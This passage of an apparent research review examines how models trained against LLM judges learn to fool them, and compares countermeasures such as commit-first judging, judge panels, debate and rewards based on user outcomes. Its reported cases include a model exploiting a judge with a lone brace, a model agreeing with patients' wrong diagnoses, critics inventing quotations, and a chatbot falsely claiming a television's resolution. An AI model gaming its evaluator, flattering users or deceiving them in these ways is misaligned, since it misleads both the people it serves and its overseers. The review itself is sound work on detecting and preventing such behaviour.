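Retraining can also introduce weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 per cent, compared with 93.3 for the original). But it accepted a lone opening brace on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. A developer who retrains a judge therefore needs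 to repeat the whole audit, including the tests with empty replies.

Blocking one weakness at a time achieves little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the model had exploited before. The model exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Rewriting the judge's instructions has limits too. Wahi rewrote them six times to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to reference scores, and the improvement soon levelled off.

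Checked answers can also go directly into the reward. Suppose an answer key sets the reward for a share s of the training questions and the judge scores the rest. If the judge accepts convincing wrong answers more often than correct ones, by a margin b, correct answers earn more on average only when

s > b ÷ (1 + b)

Checking 2 per cent of the questions is enough for a margin of 2 percentage points, but a margin of 30 points requires checking 23 per cent. The calculation assumes that the helper behaves the same way on both kinds of question. It also uses raw rewards, so the threshold would differ under group relative policy optimization, which rescales the rewards for each question.

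In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) show how a mixed reward can fail. They trained a small model to answer patients who suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model got 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient, so always agreeing with the patient would average 0.75 points. A model that ignored the suggestion would have to be right about three times in four to match that. Although the correct answer always scored higher than the flattering one, a model that often couldn't find the correct answer scored better by agreeing with the patient, and the trained model learned to go along with patients' mistakes.

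The questions with answer keys also need to look like those without. Keys are easiest to get for subjects such as school arithmetic, and a helper could learn to be accurate there and merely persuasive elsewhere. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users, and it learned to treat the gullible 2 per cent of them differently from the rest, so a helper could plausibly learn to distinguish two kinds of question. Once a checked question helps to set the reward, it can no longer serve as a hidden anchor for the audit, so the developer has to keep a separate set for that purpose.

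## Changing how the judge reaches its verdict

Correcting a judge's scores doesn't change the helper's incentive, so researchers have also tried to make the judge harder to fool. They still use a language model as the judge but change what it must do before it accepts an answer.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself did not stop it from accepting most wrong answers. Zhou's standard instructions included this request, and the judge accepted 89 per cent of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on a set of 128 questions. When Zhou added an explicit instruction to work out the answer before scoring and to reject anything uncertain, the judge still accepted 72 per cent.

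Commit-first judging reduced this to 1.2 per cent. The judge still sees the question and the proposed answer, but it must first write "My answer:" followed by its own answer. It then compares the two answers and accepts the proposed one only if they match. The procedure also worked for Llama 3.1 8B. When that judge only scored answers, it accepted correct ones just 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With commit-first judging, the difference was 91 points, and the judge accepted 3.5 per cent of wrong answers.

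In blind solving, the judge doesn't see the proposed answer. It solves the problem itself, and the proposed answer passes only if it matches the judge's. On the full test set, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 97 per cent of correct answers and about 1 per cent of wrong ones, both before and after the model's training. Commit-first judging rejected wrong answers about as well even though the judge could see the proposed answer, so Zhou concludes that the judge's commitment to an answer is what matters.

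Some of the improvement may come from extra calculation. The standard judge had at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation, so it could score without working anything out. In a later experiment, the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and could reason step by step. But a model can still learn to fool a judge that has room to reason. The judge in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues wrote assessments of about 3,000 words at first, and the model still learned to fool it. In work by Liu and colleagues, judges trained to reason before scoring produced models that a stronger judge rated highly, but those models earned their ratings with adversarial outputs, which also fooled GPT-4.1 on a widely used benchmark.

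Developers who use standard software are unlikely to get commit-first judging by default. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 relevant configurations used commit-first judging. In nine, the judge was instructed to work step by step with the proposed answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed for Zhou. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typing error. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but anyone can check these findings against the published software.

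### The limit on an independent judge's errors

A simple argument explains why commit-first judging works. Suppose the judge's own answer does not depend on the one proposed, and the judge accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes in general:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

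Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so its limit was 7 per cent. The measured rate of 1.2 per cent is lower because the judge must also get the same wrong number as the helper, which seems to have happened in roughly one in six of its mistakes. If a question has only two possible answers, any two wrong answers match, so the rate reaches the limit.

The formula can also test whether a judge answers independently. A judge that accepts 72 per cent of wrong answers, when answering independently would limit it to 7 per cent, must be influenced by the proposed answer. Zhou uses the excess of 0.649 to estimate how much information passes from the proposed answer to the judge's own. If the judge solves the problem and then compares answers, its own answer must carry at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information about the proposed one, slightly more than the answer to one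 yes-or-no question.

The accuracy in the formula is the judge's accuracy on the questions the helper gets wrong, which may be much lower than its average. Suppose the helper fails on 20 questions out of 100 and the judge fails on 10. If the judge's 10 failures are all among the helper's 20, the limit is 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent. A judge from the same model family as the helper may well do poorly on the same questions, so a developer should measure the judge's accuracy on the helper's failures separately.

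Commit-first judging also rejects every correct answer to a question that the judge answers incorrectly itself. This is a serious drawback on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. GPT-4o solved only 42 per cent of the integration problems used by Simonds and colleagues, so with commit-first judging it would probably have rejected more than half of the correct answers from the model it was helping to train.

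### The verdict as a reward

Zhou repeated the training with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the rise in false acceptances did not recur. Blind solving also prevented the inflation when Gemma 3 12B wrote the answers and Qwen3 4B judged them. In each of three runs, the number of answers accepted stayed within one of the number that were correct.

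Accuracy did not rise in either experiment. That is weak evidence against the reward, because even training on the answer key raised the Qwen model's accuracy by only 3 points. Zhou's results show that blind solving can keep approval from diverging from accuracy, but not how much a model with more to learn would gain from it.

The reward for an answer is, on average, the probability that the judge would write that answer itself. Suppose a judge attempts a question ten times, gets the right answer four times and gives six different wrong answers once each. The right answer then gets an average reward of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.1, so training favours the right answer even though the judge is usually wrong. If the judge instead gave the same wrong answer six times, training would favour that mistake. In effect, training treats the judge's most common answer as correct, and the helper learns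 to give it.

This is a problem when the judge is also the user model. If the user model can already solve the task, it hardly needs help. If it can't, it will reject help that would have corrected it and approve help that repeats its mistake, which in effect trains the helper to be sycophantic. A developer could avoid this by using a more capable judge during training, or by giving the judge more time to think than the user model will have in practice. Zhou's judge had more time to think than the model that wrote the answers.

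The extra computation can be small, because the judge can solve each question once and compare that solution with every answer the helper writes, as Gozel's judge did.

### When the judge can't solve the task

Zhou also tested the rule on programming. Each judge again picked the best of 16 programs written by the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much each judge overstated the share of its picks that passed the hidden unit tests, in percentage points.

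| Judge | Scoring only | After sketching its own solution | After writing a complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reported | 30.8 | Not reported |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but even the largest judge overstated the pass rate by about 20 points. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge has to decide whether the proposed program agrees with its own solution, and it can get that wrong too. The limit on false acceptances applies only where software can match the answers exactly.

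Gozel found that the rule could improve a judge's performance on one task and worsen it on another. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions in 12 rounds of eight functions each, and each new round started from the two highest-scoring functions of the last. Half the score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then used a hidden set of tests to count the functions that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong.

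One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. With ordinary scoring, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 of 96 in the other were wrong but received high scores. They merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch, and the judge cited this behaviour as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, neither run had any wrong functions with high scores.

On another task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of highly rated wrong functions from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed text. In one run, the functions ended up with an average score of 0.99 but passed 66.7 per cent of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. The generator solved the remaining two tasks from the start, so they could not test the rule.

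Before relying on a judge, a developer can test whether it can solve some of the tasks itself. Gozel ran this test three times per task, for about 15 pence with Opus and 3 pence with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task every time, while Opus solved it only once. This is consistent with Haiku's ordinary scoring, which let through only 4 wrong functions out of 96. A cheaper judge can therefore be better for a particular task.

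Three attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If Opus solves the interval task only a third of the time, commit-first judging worked in both runs partly by luck, because each run depended on a single solution. A developer could reduce this risk by having the judge solve each task several times and dropping tasks on which its solutions disagree. But this would not catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

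Graders can make large errors when they compare work with a wrong solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports tests of several models on 1,151 school and university physics questions. The models' marks were off by an average of about 4 to 12 per cent of the total when they had a correct solution or none, and by about 29 to 60 per cent when they had a deliberately false one. The larger error arose partly because the models gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution. A judge that commits to a wrong answer of its own compares work with a false solution in much the same way.

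Many kinds of help contain no answer to compare with the judge's own. A hint that leaves out the final answer would fail a commit-first test, however useful it was. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work the judge might commit to criteria or tests instead, but has not tried this. The rule is better suited to a critic that has to say whether a draft is correct, because the judge can reach its own verdict first. But that question has only two possible answers, so the judge would accept a wrong verdict whenever its own was also wrong.

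### Panels of judges

If one judge can be fooled, a developer might require several to agree. Zhou tried this with judges from three companies and accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that the judges accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
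| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. The table shows the panel's best run, and its average over three runs was 65 per cent. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48 per cent, in that best run.

The judges' mistakes are related because all three respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50 per cent of wrong answers, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5 per cent of the time. Instead, all three accept 73 per cent (0.9³) of the plausible answers and almost none of the others, or about 36 per cent of all wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer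 look plausible, the panel accepts 73 per cent of them.

Changing the voting rule does not solve this. Zhou proves that if each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. When every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too. The proof doesn't cover judges that respond to something other than plausibility, such as whether the answer matches their own solution.

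Making the panel's verdict the reward led to more false acceptances. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the training, went from accepting 56 per cent of wrong answers to 85 per cent, so the model had learned to write mistakes that convince judges in general.

Other studies have measured how little a panel's extra votes can add. A standard formula estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

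independent votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 votes, and finds that using different model families, prompts or training seeds does not remove the shared errors.

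Earlier work on reward models reached mixed conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five rewards or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither method reduced true quality, as measured by a larger reward model. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model to avoid a drop in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

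Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, particularly when the members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. But all the members shared certain preferences, and training exploited them. About 8 per cent of answers in the human preference data contained lists, but after training, roughly 50 per cent of the chat assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy.

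The different data may explain the disagreement, because a panel mainly protects against mistakes that its members do not share. Coste and colleagues labelled their data with another model and added random errors, which different reward models are likely to fit differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences in two of their three tasks, and a bias in those preferences, such as favouring longer answers, can pass to every reward model trained on them.

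Universities can make a verdict more independent by having someone other than the teacher grade the exam. At the US Naval Academy, instructors' effects on exam results were much less closely related to their effects on course grades in subjects where a committee graded the exam than in subjects where instructors graded their own. The committee's grades seem to contain more information that is missing from the instructor's, although the subjects also differ in other ways. An outside examiner checks what the student learned but does not make the student a better judge of the teacher.

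### Judges that run code

A judge can also check an answer by running a program. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write Python code, run it and use the results in their verdicts. In one test, the response had to be a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. The trained judge counted 58 O's in the first letter and 60 in the second, noticed lower-case text in the second, and correctly chose the first. An ordinary Qwen3 8B judge tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second.

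Giving a judge a tool to run code can make it less accurate if it hasn't been trained to use the tool. On a benchmark of checkable tasks, Qwen3 8B scored single answers correctly 61.1 per cent of the time without the tool and 56.7 per cent with it. After training, its accuracy with the tool rose to about 70 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, improved from 61.9 to 67.1 per cent with the tool and no training. So before using the tool, a developer should compare the judge's error rates with and without it.

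The training also requires examples with known verdicts, and Xu, Chen and colleagues used about 26,000 pairs of better and worse answers. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training, they trained another judge on the same data without code. The judge with code did better on reasoning and on following precise instructions, while the one without did slightly better on chat and safety. Code helps with counting and calculation, but it helps little in deciding whether advice is tactful or a summary leaves out something important.

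They also used the judge to pick the best of several answers from other models. On programming and competition mathematics, its picks were 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate than those of another reasoning judge. They left its use as a training reward to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would hold up against a helper that keeps searching for mistakes the judge misses. Running code can remove errors of calculation, but the judge still decides what to test. If it incorrectly treated (1, 2) and (3, 4) as pairs that should merge, it would probably write a test requiring that result, and the faulty function would pass.

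### Debate and the single adviser

A developer can have another model point out the helper's mistakes so that the judge doesn't have to find them all. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. A helper scored only by approval has no such opponent. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer and a less capable judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes that human judges made in earlier consultancy experiments to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

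*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements on nine sets of questions. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on those verdicts would have reinforced the adviser's mistakes along with its correct answers. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, but slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

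Debate was less impressive when compared with a judge that answered the question alone. It helped when only the debaters could read the source text, because their quotations gave the judge evidence it lacked. It brought little or no improvement when the judge could see everything. None of these models had been trained on the judge's verdicts, so the experiment could not show what happens when verdicts from a debate are used as a reward.

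Training made the contrast between debate and consultancy clearer. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an earlier judge that believed a single adviser about 90 per cent of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and then trained models to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but more persuasive single advisers didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

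A critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject noticeably more correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and debate made no difference. The judges in those pairs also checked the answers much less often once a critic had given its opinion, and relied on that opinion instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily check beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better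 than the judge.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used debate to set the training reward. One model played both the solver and the critic, and the judge voted eight times on each solution after reading the critique. If six votes favoured the solver, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. On competition mathematics, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for training on the judge's verdicts alone and 77.3 per cent for training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, whereas it fell with training on the judge's verdicts alone. This stability is more useful than the higher peak when a developer has no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

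Debate worked only after a lot of adjustment. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them brought more reward. Training was also slower, and critics that did not train alongside the solver did not improve on the judge alone.

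When Kenton and colleagues used the judge whose reasoning they had restricted, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level achieved with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that such replies made no measurable difference, but their models were not learning from the verdicts, so they had no chance to develop these tactics.

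Similar experiments have produced less favourable results. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. They note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, whereas their own model still had room to improve. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by selecting the most successful arguments from several attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better critiques added little.

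A critic that can recognise the truth may still struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. A developer with enough checked answers to train a critic may therefore do better to let the critic give the verdict than to have it argue before a weaker judge.

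## Rewarding the helper for what its user later gets right

A developer with an answer key can check the user model's final answer instead of the helper's text. The developer can then reward even a hint that contains no answer. The reward is the user model's success rate with the help minus its success rate without it.

In the jacket example, the wrong sum would earn −0.3, the truism 0, and the hint that the judge rejected 0.5. Group relative policy optimization turns these rewards into advantages of about −1.1, −0.2 and 1.3, so training now favours the hint.

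This reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the help. The developer still needs an independent way to judge correctness, but only for the user model's answers, which are often easier to check than advice.

### Small teachers for larger students

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, short for weak-to-strong transfer, use this reward to train a helper that is much smaller than its user. They call the helper the teacher and the user model the student. For each question, training works as follows:

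1. The student answers ten times without help, and its average score becomes the baseline.
2. The teacher writes instructions for answering the question.
3. The student answers several times with those instructions in its prompt.
4. Group relative policy optimization updates the teacher, with the student's new average minus the baseline as the reward.

In the mathematics experiments, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the main student had 7 billion. The student answered ten times with each set of instructions. Ge and colleagues report relative improvements of 98 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 45 per cent on GSM8K. A 98 per cent improvement could mean, for example, a rise from 40 to 79 correct answers in 100. The trained teacher beat every simpler method, except with one student on GSM8K.

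The same small teachers did not produce this improvement before training. A stronger adviser did not always help, since instructions from GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered results on GSM8K.

The largest reported gain, 134 per cent, is the least convincing. It comes from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, which has no correct answers to check against. Two small reward models scored the student's replies, and the same two measured the final improvement. The teacher was therefore still learning to raise an approval score, though for the student's text rather than its own, and no independent measure shows that the replies got better.

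### Explanations that a student can follow

Scoring every piece of help by running the user model many times is slow. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoid most of that work. Their teacher model receives a problem with its correct solution and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. The researchers then give a student model the problem and the explanation and calculate the probability the student assigns to each token of the correct solution, so the student doesn't have to write anything.

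The reward has two parts:

reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

understanding = average log-probability of the solution's tokens + 0.01 × the lowest of them

surprise = average divergence over the explanation's tokens + 0.01 × the largest of them

Log-probabilities are never above zero, and they approach zero as the student becomes more certain of the correct solution. The divergence compares the teacher's prediction of each next token in the explanation, made after seeing the solution, with the student's prediction, made from the problem and the explanation so far. A large divergence means that the explanation jumps to something the student could not have expected. The small extra terms make one impossible step count even when the average over a long text is good.

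In an example with invented figures that leaves out the small terms, an explanation that copies out the solution has an almost perfect understanding score of −0.05 but a surprise of 0.9, so its reward is −0.05 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.75. A step-by-step explanation with an understanding score of −0.30 and a surprise of 0.2 earns −0.30 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.90. The step-by-step explanation earns the higher reward, but it would earn the lower one if the reward contained only understanding.

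When Cetin and colleagues trained the teacher without the surprise term, it learned to copy the solution into its explanation. They then fine-tuned new students on explanations from different sources and tested the students, without help, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Source of the explanations | Average score of a 7-billion-parameter student on three tests |
|---|---|
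| None (student before fine-tuning) | 39.2 |
| Teacher rewarded for understanding only | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with its text cleaned up afterwards | 46.6 |
| Teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5 |

Students did worse with explanations that merely repeated the solution than with no explanations. The full reward made a 7-billion-parameter teacher at least competitive with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller teacher's 2.9-point lead could be chance, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems and each student answered once. The 15-point gap between the two versions of the reward is much too large to be chance.

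The explanations also worked for a student with 32 billion parameters, which scored 73.2 after learning from the small teacher and 71.5 after learning from DeepSeek-R1. On Countdown, the number puzzle, the teacher wrote explanations for puzzles it had never trained on. Students trained on those explanations did better than models trained directly on the puzzles with reinforcement learning.

Probability is only a proxy for learning, so Cetin and colleagues checked whether it predicted students' results. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by reward. They trained one student on the top-ranked explanation of each problem, another on the second-ranked, and so on. The students' test results followed the ranking, with a correlation above .89. Few approval scores have passed such a direct test, but the explanations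 came from a teacher that had not yet learned to raise the reward.

This teacher needs the correct solution whenever it writes, not just during training, so it can only write lessons from problems that have already been solved.

### Tutors that may not state the answer

Another way to prevent copying is to keep the answer from the student. In SHERPA, the tutoring method of Xu and colleagues, the tutor first solves the problem privately, then exchanges up to ten messages with the student. After that, the student attempts the same problem eight times. A checking model intercepts any message that contains the final answer or a calculation that works out to it, but the tutor may still give intermediate steps.

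Most of the simulated students also accept only one kind of teaching. One accepts only explanations of what was wrong with its last attempt, for example, and another accepts only messages that divide the problem into subgoals. If a message doesn't fit, the student never receives it and the tutor gets a complaint instead. Xu and colleagues imposed these preferences because student models from three families responded best to much the same teaching, even though they differed in how much they learned.

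The student solved 36 per cent of the test problems without a tutor. The table shows its success after tutoring. PedagogicalRL is an earlier method that rewards a tutor when the student succeeds and when judges find that the tutor was helpful and withheld the answer. Xu and colleagues trained a version of it for comparison.

| Tutor | Student without a preference | Average over seven kinds of student |
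|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| PedagogicalRL | 63.0% | 52.7% |
| SHERPA, trained only with students without a preference | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| SHERPA, trained with four kinds of student | 76.2% | 69.0% |

Rewarding improvement clearly worked, but with an ordinary student it did no better than PedagogicalRL's mixture of results and verdicts. The larger gain came from varying the students. Part of the reason may be that some preferences forced the tutor into a better style than it would have found by itself, since a reward for results can reinforce good teaching only after the tutor has tried it. A tutor that practised only with students who wanted subgoals reached 78.7 per cent with students who had no preference, the best result of any trained tutor.

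Penalising the tutor directly for rejected messages did not help. A penalty of 0.25 left average success at 69.1 per cent, and a penalty of 0.5 cut it to 57.5 per cent. The penalty may have trained the tutor more to get messages past the checking model and less to help the student.

Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high school teachers to compare short replies from the trained and untrained tutors. Leaving out ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor 79.6 per cent of the time. The tutor they preferred also had the better results, and neither tutor had been trained on the teachers' approval.

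A helper trained for one user model may not suit another. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, the success rate was 37.5 per cent with the untrained tutor, 53.5 per cent with the tutor trained on varied students, and 33.1 per cent with the tutor trained only on students without a preference. A developer who replaces the user model therefore has to measure the helper's effect again.

### Critics rewarded for the revision

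A critic can likewise be rewarded for the quality of the draft the user model revises after reading its critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with computer programs. The training software runs each revised program to see whether it works, and the critic learns from the result, so people don't need to write example critiques.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only for whether the user model's revision was correct could become too conservative and encourage the model to leave its answer unchanged. Adding a reward for correcting wrong answers made critics too aggressive, so they also persuaded the user model to change correct answers.

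Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are correct. A critic that always approves leaves the user model with 60 correct answers. Suppose also that a critic that always objects repairs 12 of the 40 wrong drafts but spoils 18 of the 60 correct ones, which leaves 54. Rewarding final correctness favours the first critic, while rewarding only repairs favours the second, because it loses nothing for the 18 drafts it spoils. Neither critic can tell a correct draft from a wrong one, so Critique-RL also rewards the critic directly for recognising which drafts are correct.

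*ProCrit* (2026) combines the two rewards in a system for detecting sarcasm in pictures with text. Its critic earns one reward for scoring correct drafts high and wrong ones low, and another for its comments, but only if a frozen model's revision improves on the draft. Comments that change nothing count as neutral, so the critic gains nothing by adding routine remarks.

Some of the damage can come from the user model. *ReCrit* (2026) notes that a final answer may be wrong because the problem was too hard or because the model gave up a correct answer under criticism. It trains the model that receives the criticism, with a different reward for each combination of right and wrong answers before and after the criticism. A developer whose user model is frozen can't do this, but can still count repaired and spoiled drafts separately, since the average doesn't distinguish them.

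Developers should also compare a revision made with a critic's help to one made without it, instead of to the first draft, because a model may improve its draft simply by trying again. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a writing test where first drafts averaged 72.3 points. Revising without any critique added 1.0 point, revising with a critique of some other text added 0.6, and revising with the best critic's comments added 2.8. About a third of that last gain would therefore have come without the critic.

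### Training on a rating and training on a result

The most direct way to test approval as a reward would be to train two copies of the same helper, one on its user's ratings and the other on its user's results. Two experiments come close to this, with very different outcomes.

Kim and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as critics, each with a different reward. Another copy of the model, the writer, revised text using the critiques, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the judge. The first reward was the judge's rating of the critique alone. The second was how much the revision improved the text, according to the judge. For the third, the judge saw the critique and revision together and assessed whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

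The top row of the table shows revisions made with each critic's comments. For the other rows, Kim and colleagues also trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions, then tested what it wrote without a critic.

| Test | Reward: rating of the critique | Reward: gain in the revision | Reward: both judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, revised texts | 74.2 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| WritingBench, trained writer | 75.2 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
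| HelloBench, open questions | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| HelloBench, creative texts | 49.8 | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Research reports, expected points covered | 74.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Training on the gain was hardly better than training on the rating, and it was worse on creative texts, though the scores for creative texts varied by several points between repeated tests. Judging the critique and the revision together worked best throughout.

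This finding doesn't show that ratings are generally as good as results. A model judge scored the gain too, so the experiment compares two kinds of approval. The judge was much larger than the critic and was not the model that used the critique. Kim and colleagues also found that when they replaced a small critic with a larger one, the judge rated the critiques higher, but the revisions hardly improved on average.

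The difference was much clearer in a simulated shop built by Liang and colleagues. Simulated customers chose the better of two conversations, either before or after learning how their purchase had turned out. Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on each set of choices and tested both chatbots on 200 people.

The researchers also calculated what each purchase was worth to the customer. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement as −1. Buying a suitable product counted as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

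| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Worth of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the end-of-conversation ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, and would have chosen the worse one if forced to pick. On average, customers of that chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. It had learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had the resolution the customer wanted.

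Liang and colleagues call their method hindsight simulation, because a model can simulate the consequences, which avoids waiting for real ones. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. An inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it would not reward exaggeration.

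The training signal is still a customer's opinion, though a better informed one. In the test with people, customers who bought nothing got no further information, so they could not lower their rating of a chatbot that had wrongly told them nothing was suitable. With a user model, the same method would mean running the model's code or checking its answer before asking it to rate the help. If the developer can do that, the result could serve as the reward, and the rating would be useful mainly for qualities the check doesn't cover.

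### Noise and cost

Results have a practical disadvantage compared with ratings: a language model given the same prompt twice may succeed once and fail once. Suppose a user model solves a problem half the time alone and 60 per cent of the time with a certain hint. The developer tests it ten times in each condition, as Ge and colleagues do in mathematics. The standard errors are

without the hint: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.158

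with the hint: √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10) = 0.155

difference: √(0.158² + 0.155²) = 0.22

The hint raises the user model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but an estimate from ten runs with the hint and ten without it has an error of 22 points. About one time in four, the user model will do worse in the runs with the hint, so the helper will get a negative reward for a useful hint. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 200 runs in each condition.

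The error in the baseline does not affect training, because all the hints for one problem share the same baseline. The errors in the runs with help do affect it. If another hint leaves the success rate at 50 per cent and each hint gets ten runs, the useless one will score higher about one time in four. When all the hints are equally good, their scores will still differ by chance, and the algorithm scales up those differences as if they were real.

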